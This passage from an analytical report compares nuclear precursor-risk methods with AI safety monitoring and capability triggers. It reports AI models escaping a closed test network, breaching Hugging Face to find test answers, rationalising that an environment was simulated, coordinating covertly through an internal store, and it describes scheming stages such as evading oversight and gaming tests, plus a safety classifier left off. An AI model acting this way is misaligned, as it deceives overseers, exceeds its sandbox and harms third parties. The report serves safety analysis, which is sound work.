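The NRC partly avoids this double counting. When a reactor shuts down suddenly while some equipment is broken, its analysts calculate both kinds of probability and keep the higher one. But that rule applies only within a single event, so it doesn't prevent double counting across separate events. Wheatley and colleagues want a stricter definition of precursors for this reason. They also object to giving an actual accident a probability of one, as the NRC did for Three Mile Island, because a valve that stuck open there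 might have closed on another day. An error of a factor of two or three is tolerable in an estimate meant to be right to within a factor of ten, but it would matter to a regulator whose limit was close to the estimate.

### The estimates against real accidents

Wheatley and colleagues calculated precursor-based frequencies for four groups of countries and counted the core-damage accidents separately. Multiplying the frequencies by the reactor-years gives the number of accidents expected from the near misses.

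| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents expected from near misses | Damaged cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 (Chernobyl) |

In total, 3.2 accidents were expected and five occurred, a difference well within chance. The estimate used near misses from both before and after the accidents, so it was not a forecast. Outside the United States, the researchers also had to translate rough severity scores into probabilities.

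The main weakness of adding up precursors as if they were independent is that it gives a fair estimate of how often accidents start but a poor one of how much can fail at once. In Japan, the expected number of accidents was 0.4, so three or more would have been less than 1 per cent likely if the three Fukushima reactors had failed independently. They failed together because one tsunami flooded the site. Counted as a single event, Fukushima had about a 32 per cent chance. The same tsunami caused major flooding at Fukushima Daini, a second plant nearby, but one of its four outside power lines survived and the operators saved all the reactors.

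The American reactor record since 1980 cannot confirm the method. Wheatley and colleagues estimate 0.00006 core-damage accidents per reactor-year for that period, and none occurred in 3,440 reactor-years. A rate 14 times higher would also be compatible with having no accidents.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Wheatley and colleagues find that the estimated frequency fell a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, as plants made expensive changes. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the NRC's reports, because the programme repeatedly changed its risk models and its rules for selecting events. But the studies of 1969–79 and 1980–81 used the same rules, and the estimate fell from 0.0023 in the first to 0.00016 in the second. Part of that fall may only reflect the earlier study's decision to assign Three Mile Island a probability of one.

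### What the risk models had left out

Precursors also help test whether the event trees are complete. Sattison makes this an aim of any precursor programme, because a risk model may be inadequate if analysts cannot fit a noteworthy event into it. The NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists a "partial check" on the main accident scenarios among the programme's purposes.

Wheatley and colleagues report that 30 per cent of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the risk models, although engineers had been building such models for a quarter of a century by 2000. The missing precursors need not account for 30 per cent of the risk, since some may have been mild. The paper attributes the models to the NRC, while a companion paper, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, attributes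 them to the plants themselves, though both cite the same NRC document.

### Near-miss ratios and missing reports

Analysts don't need an event tree if they know how many near misses occur for each accident. This approach suits offshore drilling, where a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas) usually begins as a "kick", an unwanted flow into the well that the crew normally stops. In an invented example, drillers in several seas have had 2,000 kicks and four blowouts, or one blowout per 500 kicks. A new field has had 50 kicks in 400 wells and no blowouts. At the pooled ratio, analysts would expect 0.1 blowouts from those 50 kicks, or one per 4,000 wells. They could conclude only that the rate is probably below one per 134 wells if they relied on the new field's blowout record alone.

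The ratio comes from pooled data, but the new field needs an honest count of its own kicks. If its crews report only half of them, the estimated risk halves. The estimate is also too low if its crews are worse at stopping kicks than those elsewhere.

Even the nuclear record has gaps. Operators do not usually have to report a fault in one part of a system that has a working duplicate, so the NRC may not learn that two such faults overlapped. One of the ten precursors of 2024, a generator that failed a test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, came to light through an inspection finding, not an operator's report. In most countries, operators need not tell anyone outside the company about the thousands of minor events that fall below the reporting level. Wheatley and colleagues cite a description of these events as "currently lost learning opportunities". In 2018 they knew of no country except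 the United States that published its precursor results.

### AI close calls in 2025 and 2026

The clearest candidate for an AI precursor is a July 2026 incident that OpenAI called a "warning shot". OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models inside a closed network when the models found a way out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

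According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described another escape the day before it disclosed its part in the breach. It had paused a pre-release model that had left its closed environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents during tests of its own models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month later, reports that they happened in environments run by outside testers. In one, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, the model correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself they were simulated.

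Criminals and spies have also misused released models. Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025. It spent ten days mapping the campaign while banning accounts and notifying the targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Some of these operations had victims, so they are near misses only relative to a much worse outcome.

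The third kind of candidate is a safeguard that fails without anyone noticing, like the broken generator. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and its policy lists them among the safeguards for the chemical and biological threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the report's figures of about 50,000 people with access and some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even the least skilled attackers that the policy is concerned with. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so no reviewer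 would have seen a suspicious conversation.

Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the defences. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says that finding it is evidence that other unknown gaps of the same kind are more likely to exist.

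### What the reporting laws will collect

Companies disclosed much of this voluntarily. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A precursor programme cannot depend on voluntary disclosure. Sattison's list of requirements includes giving companies incentives to take part and removing obstacles to honest reporting, such as trade secrets and fear of the consequences.

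California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind, which can occur without any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this significantly raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out.

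The Hugging Face breach might fall under the fourth kind, because OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception. But a lawyer could dispute whether the models deceived the company and how much the episode raised catastrophic risk. The classifier gap does not fit any of the four kinds, because nobody was harmed, no model deceived anyone, and the weights were not exfiltrated.

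The European Union's code of practice has a broader list. Signatories report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach probably belongs on that list as a cybersecurity breach, but a safeguard that was off for eleven months without known consequences probably does not.

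Both regimes mainly collect reports of accidents. The American nuclear rule also covers safety functions that fail without consequence, so the NRC receives reports of broken generators. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a safeguard named in a developer's published policy was not running, whether or not anyone exploited the lapse. California's law will also be of little use to outside analysts, because the state will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2027.

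Public databases of AI incidents cannot fill the gap, because they rely on the press. The OECD, for example, runs a monitor that labels incidents and hazards from news articles. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), records the publication of a risk report as an event. Counts from such a source rise when journalists become more interested or companies disclose more.

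### Trying the nuclear method on AI

In the NRC's terms, the Hugging Face breach is an initiating event, like a loss of grid power, and the classifier gap is a degraded condition, like a broken generator. To score the breach, an analyst would have to list what else had to go wrong before it became a catastrophe. The models might have had to keep their access after discovery, spread to systems that nobody could shut down, and then do something far more harmful than cheating on a test. If each of these steps has a probability of 0.1, the breach scores 0.001. If each has a probability of 0.5, it scores 0.125, which is 125 times higher. No existing record could show which probability is closer to the truth.

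Nuclear analysts also began with crude event trees. Their first set covered the whole American industry with two types of reactor and four starting events, which Sattison considers adequate for industry-wide estimates. They could estimate the probability of each branch because they had counted each safety function's failures and estimated how often it had been called on. They also agreed on the end point, a damaged core. AI analysts must consider several end points, from engineered pandemics to loss of control, and must estimate the branch probabilities by expert judgement, as the builders of risk models for AI harm do.

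The extra risk from the classifier gap is the number of people who had access and wanted to make a weapon, multiplied by how much the missing classifiers raised each person's chance of success. The review found no such people among 50,000, so a similar group would probably contain no more than three, if the review didn't miss anyone. Nobody knows how much each person's chance would have risen. That depends on how much an unprotected model helps such a person, which is the question the capability threshold is supposed to settle. An analyst would need to know whether the threshold is in the right place before calculating how close the gap came to causing harm.

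The denominators are mostly missing too. The NRC knows how many reactors ran and for how long, but AI companies rarely publish how many tests they ran or how many hours their models worked unsupervised. Anthropic studied 832 cases of detected misuse in detail, but these were only some of the accounts it had banned, and nobody can count the misuse it did not detect. One useful exception is Anthropic's statement to Congress that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. If Anthropic found its three reported incidents in that review, the rate is about one in 47,000 runs, with a plausible range of one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

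Such a rate applies only to the models and conditions that produced it. Wheatley and colleagues justify pooling reactors on the grounds that most belong to one generation, share a few designs and face the same kinds of hazard. AI models, however, change within months, and OpenAI found that the rate at which agents secretly shared data with one another rose during a single training run. OpenAI's tests after the incident also showed that a model could be over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so a rate averaged over both settings would not be accurate for either.

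Disclosure dates can mislead as well. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found an incident from April. Three disclosures came within eleven days partly because one company's finding prompted another to look, so the cluster is weaker evidence of a sudden surge in incidents than it seems.

### What the close calls do reveal

Even without probabilities, an incident can show a route that the risk assessment left out. Anthropic wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks used an internal software store as a message board, shared their findings and divided up the work. Assessing each agent separately would have underestimated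 what they could do together. The American nuclear models missed 30 per cent of notable precursors after decades of refinement, so developers should expect their first risk assessments to miss more.

Incidents also show how long a problem lasts before anyone deals with it.

| Problem | Time before the company recognised it |
|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | 9 days |
| Contractors using Anthropic models without permission | Several weeks |
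| OpenAI's models reaching the internet from a closed network | 8 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's test incidents | About 3 months |
| Classifiers off for Anthropic's contractors | 11 months |

An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know what it meant. An outsider told Anthropic about the contractors, and the company cut off their access within 90 minutes. In both cases the people who could act lacked information that someone else already had.

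These delays belong in the buffer formula for a simulated trigger, in which L is the number of months safeguards take to build. The formula assumes that everyone knows whether the safeguards are working. For the contractors' traffic, the classifiers took effect eleven months later than Anthropic believed. If ability doubles every four months, eleven months is 2.75 doublings, which would use up most of the 3.25-doubling buffer in the worked example.

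OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company had not switched this monitoring on for those tests. The claim is plausible, but it probably overstates how well the monitor would have done, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. March, Sproull and Tamuz warned that an organisation can read a close call as evidence of danger or of safety, and OpenAI's claim favours the safety reading.

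A close call can also show that a capability test understates what a model can do. OpenAI was running a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents stuck on these tasks drove most of the activity, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would want more proof. None of this raised their scores, so a developer that looked only at the results would have missed the best evidence of what its models could do. OpenAI (2026) concluded that hacking abilities seen in controlled tests carry over to real systems. If a trigger depends on test scores, such an incident is a warning of under-elicitation, and it shows that the models can do at least what they did in the incident.

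Developers have so far acted on these lessons by judgement. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change. A rule written in advance would have avoided part of that disagreement. The NRC has such a rule, with a target of no events in a year with a conditional probability of 0.001 or more. The latest event on its list to reach that level was in 2002.

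OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for its monitors. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This trigger is based on models' behavior rather than their capabilities, and it may fire often enough for OpenAI to adjust it using the false alarms.

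## Precursor capabilities as early warning

A monitor that responds to a model's behavior cannot fire until that behavior has started. For an earlier signal, developers look for precursor capabilities, the simpler abilities they expect a model to gain before a dangerous one. For example, if a model must be able to troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure before it can coach a novice through making a weapon, developers can test for troubleshooting and start building safeguards when a model passes.

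Precursors could also supply some of the missing track record. They appear more often than catastrophes and do little harm, so researchers can check how well they work as warnings. Researchers have done this in two sets of experiments, with very different results.

### Counting the steps to a dangerous ability

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) took the idea of precursory capabilities from the event trees that nuclear engineers use. Precursory capabilities are "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the dangerous action. For example, a thief who wants to empty a bank vault has to be able to open locks, which takes technical knowledge and skill with tools, which in turn take good hand-eye coordination. Before that, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault.

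Pistillo and Stix arrange precursor capabilities in zones that lead up to a red line. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. To scheme, the model must first be able to reason about itself and achieve goals.

| Zone | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason that others can affect it and that they may be overseeing it |
| 2 | Work out what oversight it is under, and that its goals differ from other people's |
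| 3 | Conclude that it needs to evade or disable the oversight |
| 4 | Pursue its goals covertly, and lie in tests about its abilities or goals |
| 5 | Do the same under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game its tests without anyone noticing |

Under one proposal, developers would tell government AI safety institutes as soon as a model shows a precursor capability, and the institutes would guard the information more closely as models move through the proposal's zones. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposed using the same precursor capabilities as triggers in company policies. They would replace phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which two careful readers could interpret differently.

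This scheme measures distance to the danger by the number of steps left, which doesn't show how much time is left. Models might take three years to pass the first four zones and then pass the last two in a single training run. An indispensable skill can't appear after the danger that depends on it, but both can appear at the same time. The earliest skills are poor signals because they also precede many harmless abilities. Hand-eye coordination comes before burglary, but also before surgery and playing the piano, so an alarm that responded to it would go off constantly. Later precursors are more informative, but they leave less time to respond.

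Pistillo wants a standards body to agree on a list of steps leading to each dangerous capability. He considers the objection that experts understand AI abilities too poorly, and that the abilities change too fast, for such a list to be accurate. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, and Google published four versions of its safety policy in less time. Pistillo replies that experts can start with the steps they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum can write the first draft. A shared list would make companies' safety policies easier to compare and check, but experts can agree on the order of the steps without knowing how far apart they are.

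### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", which it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, called a Critical Capability Level. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The alert should fire when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

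The distance is therefore the progress Google expects between two assessments. In the buffer formula for a simulated trigger, this is rD, the pace of progress multiplied by the time between tests. The definition leaves out L, the time it takes to build safeguards. For misuse by customers, Google can make up for this by holding the model back, because Google requires a review of the remaining risk before an outside release. Holding back the release does not help if the model is stolen during development or does harm inside the company.

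When an alert fires, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may instead move the alert threshold. It can learn from false alarms, as people who maintain older warning rules do, but it decides which alarms were false using its own estimate of the distance. The company could move the threshold several times without finding out where the danger begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, similarly criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

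The April 2026 version also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical ones. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale. It reaches the tracked level if its help creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". A model is unlikely to skip a precursor that is a milder form of the same danger, because a model that can help with a severe attack can almost certainly help with a smaller one.

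### Apollo's back-test

Pistillo and Stix wrote their papers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In February 2025, Apollo's *Precursory Capabilities* recommended using precursor capabilities as finer tripwires in company policies. Five months later, Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reported how the organisation's own precursor tests had performed.

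The evaluators wrote the precursor tests in May 2024 and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In December 2024 they published tests of scheming itself. They could then ask whether the precursor tests would have given early warning of scheming capabilities.

The precursor tests cover self-reasoning and theory of mind. In the self-reasoning tests, a model has to think about its own situation. One test asks it to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks, so it has to notice the filter and edit the list of forbidden words. In the theory-of-mind tests, the model has to keep track of what someone else knows. In one, it orders supplies for a party at which the user will learn the sex of their baby, and has to delete the doctor's emails so that the user does not see them first. The scheming tests give the model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users want something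 else, and check whether it deceives or undermines them.

Each test has easy, medium and hard versions. The easy version of the filter test tells the model about the filter and where to find the list. The medium version mentions only that something will block the word, and the hard version gives no hint. The evaluators ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded the success rates.

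The first check was whether scores fell as difficulty rose. Between easy and medium, they fell in 75.9 per cent of precursor comparisons and rose in 8.3 per cent. In scheming comparisons, they fell in 55.3 per cent and rose in 7.9 per cent. Between medium and hard, many more scores were equal, because many models scored zero on both.

The next check compared the scores with a published index of each model's general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, so general ability accounts for about 67 per cent of the variation in precursor scores but only 17 per cent of the variation in scheming scores. With 22 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant, and the one for scheming did not. The precursor tests were measuring mostly general ability, while the scheming scores depended largely on something else. The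 evaluators think part of this is propensity, since a model may be able to scheme but not do it.

The evaluators then looked for pairs of thresholds, one for the precursors and one for scheming, that would have worked as a trigger. A useful pair would support a claim such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". A model that breaks the claim is a miss, and a model above the precursor threshold that does not reach the scheming threshold is a false alarm. The evaluators tried ten thresholds on each side, which makes 100 pairs for each difficulty level and 300 in total. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high, at 0.85 for instance, that the claim was almost trivially true. Many of the pairs that would have been useful had misses, even though a search over 300 pairs on existing data will usually find some that fit by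 luck.

A precursor should also be easier than the ability it precedes, so models should score higher on it. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones. The hard precursor tests often require one unusual insight. In the filter test, the model has to detect that something is altering its words as it writes them, which hardly ever happens in ordinary use. Very capable models often did not check, and scored zero. A trigger set on the hard tests would not have fired for some models that did scheme. Straight-line fits from precursor scores to scheming scores also predicted badly, although the easy versions predicted better than the others.

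Apollo Research calls this a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against broad conclusions. Both sets of tests had known flaws, the sample was small, and other precursor tests might do better. The study also cannot show how much warning precursor tests give, because it compares the scores of finished models, not the dates they gained each ability. The result still counts against the practice at the time, because evaluators had already relied on these tests for a real model. Apollo judged the tests' reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

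### Forecasting one ability in small models

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, had far better results with much smaller models, all trained on one graphics card. The paper studied induction, the ability to recognize a sequence that occurred earlier and copy what came next. If a text has mentioned "Maria Lindqvist" once, a model with induction will predict "Lindqvist" when "Maria" appears again.

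Earlier research had worked out how language models repeat sequences from earlier in a text. At each word, one component, the previous-token head, records which word came before. A second component uses those records to find where the current word last appeared and copies what followed. The second component can't work until the previous-token head has formed, so Howe used that head as the precursor.

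Howe trained 30 models with the same settings and different random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. An alarm fired when a model's previous-token score passed 0.10. The order in which the alarms fired almost exactly matched the order in which induction appeared (rank correlation 0.977). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training before induction appeared.

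Howe also tested a simpler rule, an alarm based on the model's overall prediction error, with the level chosen in hindsight. The rank correlation was again 0.977, but the median lead was only 50 steps because the error drops when the ability is already arriving. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports the same problem in a monitor for misbehaviour that develops during further training. Its false-positive rate was only 2 per cent. But among the runs with both an alarm and a real crossing of the danger level, four alarms came before the crossing, 16 at the crossing and four after it, so the median lead was zero. Without the lead time, a high correlation or a low false-positive rate is little evidence that a warning is useful.

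Howe next turned the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. He used 15 of the 30 runs to set the margin, a window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared inside the window in all 15 of the others. Because 15 successes are still compatible with a rule that fails 18 per cent of the time, Howe fixed the rule, published it, and then trained new models to test it. The forecast was right in all 10 runs on a wider model with less repetition in its training text. It was right in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language, which is the rate expected from a 90 per cent margin.

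Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In the first languages, each word depended only on the one before it, so looking further back helped only where the text repeated itself. In a new "trap" language, the next word depended on the last two, so the previous-token head was useful even without induction. Howe trained ten models on a version of this language in which induction could not form. The precursor appeared in all ten, giving a false alarm each time.

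The fix was to require both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying itself before raising an alarm. This combination gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs where induction formed. Ten runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26 per cent. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, the upper limit is about 9 per cent.

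A second weakness was the fixed lead of 975 steps between alarm and ability. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made this lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of text per step made it 2.35 times as long. In all 80 runs that Howe could use, however, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore means that the ability should arrive around step 5,950. Forecasts based on this fraction were right five times out of five in a blind test, but Howe cannot explain the fraction, and it may differ for other abilities or larger models.

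Such a lead would be short by the standards of safety policies. If a dangerous ability appeared at the end of a three-month training run, an alarm with 15 per cent of the run left would give about two weeks' warning. A developer could pause and run careful tests in that time, but could not build the safeguards that take six months in the hand-worked example.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

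Howe's false-alarm figures depend on runs in which induction was impossible, either because the training text never repeated itself or because the model had only one layer and induction needs two. Without such runs, nobody can measure false alarms. If the ability appeared in every run, an alarm that always went off at the first step would have no misses, no false alarms and the longest possible lead.

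Testing a precursor for false alarms requires training runs in which the ability could not have appeared, for some known reason. If a run simply ended before the ability appeared, more training might have produced it, in which case the alarm would have been early and correct.

Frontier developers have no runs in which the ability was blocked from appearing. Each large training run happens once, and abilities keep growing from one model to the next, so almost any alarm is eventually followed by the ability. A developer can therefore describe any unnecessary alarm as merely early. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs by leaving out the training data that an ability needs. For example, a company could train a small model without advanced biology and check whether its precursor tests for weapons help still fire. If they do, the tests are picking up something other than progress toward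 that ability.

The trap language is probably the better guide to real precursors. Troubleshooting laboratory work, writing software and reasoning about what other people know are all useful in ordinary jobs, so models will learn them whether or not a dangerous ability follows. Any alarm that relies on one such skill could fail in the way Howe found in all ten runs.

### Why the two results differ

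Howe could train another model to get more evidence, and knew from earlier research why one component had to come before the other. The Apollo evaluators had 22 finished models and a reasonable belief that scheming requires self-reasoning and theory of mind. The capability Howe studied was also easier to measure, because a small model that can copy a sequence does so, whereas a model that can scheme might not.

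A frontier developer's position is much closer to Apollo's. According to Howe, most worrying abilities have no known precursor inside the model, each company has only one run at full scale, and a change of training method can upset the calibration. Howe had already seen the last problem in 466 runs of even simpler models, which first memorise their examples and learn the general rule much later. The monitor that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of notice under the usual training method, but lost its advantage when Howe changed the method, as frontier companies do with nearly every model.

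Some of Howe's evidence comes from models that other people trained. In seven series of public models from three families, the previous-token head always formed before induction. One OLMo-2 model had the head but no sign of induction after training on a billion words or word fragments, and had induction by the next saved version, at 21 billion. These models confirm the order of events, but they cannot show whether the head predicts when induction will appear in a particular run, because the five series from one family all used the same settings and gained induction at the same point.

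### General ability as the precursor

Since Apollo's precursor tests mostly tracked general ability, a developer might track general ability directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes companies doing this with "leading indicators", such as scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning during training. Companies can also measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, such as a scientific one. Perplexity can be measured before a model is able to answer questions. The Forum concedes that nobody can reliably translate a given improvement on such measures into real-world abilities, but a sharp departure from the usual pattern is a reason to look closer. So is an unexpectedly low score, which can mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

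Leading indicators have an advantage over other capability triggers because the action they prompt is more testing. According to the Forum, assessing a model near a threshold of concern takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, so a false alarm wastes little time. The alarm may fire for every new generation of models, and each time the closer assessment shows whether the extra testing was worthwhile. A company can therefore adjust this first threshold from experience, much as health agencies do with influenza. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, similarly places a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones. This experience helps a company decide when to test, but it doesn't establish how much ability is dangerous.

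*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to connect the two. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harmful things can take months, while new models appear from week to week. The proposal is to fit an equation to the experiments that exist:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the measured help in one harmful task, each BM is a score on a public test, and each β is how much that score matters. Once the βs are known, a new model's test scores are enough to forecast U without a new experiment. Different dangers would have different equations, since the tests that predict help with biology may not predict help with hacking.

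With only five past experiments and five public tests, the equation has as many unknowns as data points, so it can fit the past results perfectly even if it is wrong. Because the experiments are slow and expensive, new data will arrive slowly, and for some years the equation could use only one or two tests. It would also have to forecast the help from models more capable than any in the data, and a fitted line is least reliable outside the range it was fitted to.

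### When the tests run out

A precursor test stops working once every new model passes it. The Forum says a useful indicator needs "low saturation", meaning that the test still separates better models from worse ones. By 2026 many tests no longer did so. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of Anthropic's documents, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and that Anthropic wrote it could no longer use existing benchmarks to track progress in hacking. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same problem across the field. In September, Anthropic wrote that its test of whether a model can run an influence campaign "appears saturated".

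The scoring method can make a test saturate sooner. The Cybench figure used a measure that normally counts a task as solved if any one of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that solves each task only one time in ten would score 96 per cent. Allowing many attempts sensibly guards against under-elicitation, because a criminal can also try 30 times, but it hides the difference between a model that succeeds occasionally and one that succeeds every time. On CyberGym, another hacking test, the same model had one attempt per task and scored 66 per cent, which left room to measure improvement.

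A saturated test shows that a model has passed the test's highest mark, but not by how much. In one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster. The threshold for the task was 100 times, and 300 times corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that, with most of its autonomy tests saturated, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey may well be informative, since these people use the model every day. But they work at the same company and talk to one another, so they are not 16 independent observers, and the company cannot compare their answers with a score for the next model, as it could with a test score.

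When existing tests become too easy, developers write harder ones, but the new results can't be compared directly with the old. Alaska's fishery managers had the same problem when new sonar counted a different number of salmon. Developers also become less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all warned that they could not exclude harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models. It says the science of these evaluations is not fully mature and that better tests may be critical within months.

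### Precursors that arrive late or not at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that using precursor capabilities as early warning rests on unjustified assumptions that a precursor exists, that tests can detect it, and that it appears well before the dangerous capability. They describe two ways this could fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous capability appears before the next scheduled test. Or both capabilities may appear together because a third factor produces both, in which case more frequent testing would not help.

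A better way of using an existing model can raise precursor and dangerous capabilities at the same time. In one set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the examples of a common type of software flaw. After researchers gave it better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Scores on any precursor test and any danger test that depended on those tools would have jumped on the same day, without any training. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model only partly competent at each component skill might learn what it lacks while working on the task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

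A truly indispensable skill must be present when the danger arrives. But a trigger depends on a test for the skill, and a model can have the skill and fail the test, as happened with the hard version of Apollo's filter test. A model may also reach the same result without a skill that seemed indispensable. Howe's experiments partly answer these objections by showing a precursor that came first by a useful margin in run after run, but only for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood.

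How much a missing precursor matters depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model itself. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer could still find the dangerous ability through thorough testing after training, and then hold the model back. This works only if nobody steals the model and the testers are better than criminals at drawing out its abilities. When the danger is the model itself, testing after training may come too late, because harm can begin during training or internal use. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach, for example, came from an unreleased model.

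### Measuring the target

After its back-test, Apollo Research advised evaluators to try to build a direct test for the dangerous ability before settling for a precursor. A direct test avoids the weakest part of the precursor approach, the assumption that one ability predicts another. But for weapons, the closest safe test still measures a substitute for the real ability, and a test that a model passes only when it has the dangerous ability gives no advance warning.

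Evaluators can recover some lead time by making the direct test easier. A model that succeeds with detailed hints may later succeed without them. The Forum reports that some developers are therefore trying tasks with graded difficulty or partial credit. Apollo's scheming tests already come in three versions, so evaluators could use the same 22 models to check whether success on the easy version predicts success on the hard one. Howe's repaired alarm works similarly, because one of its two signals is a faint trace of the ability itself.

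The automation of AI research is the danger that companies can measure most directly, because it would happen inside the companies themselves. Google's framework allows the company to use evidence of its own progress, on the grounds that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this research than Google does. But a model reaches the first critical level for this danger only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. By the time that trigger fires, models are already improving faster than the company assumed when it set its other buffers.

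## Expert forecasts and risk models

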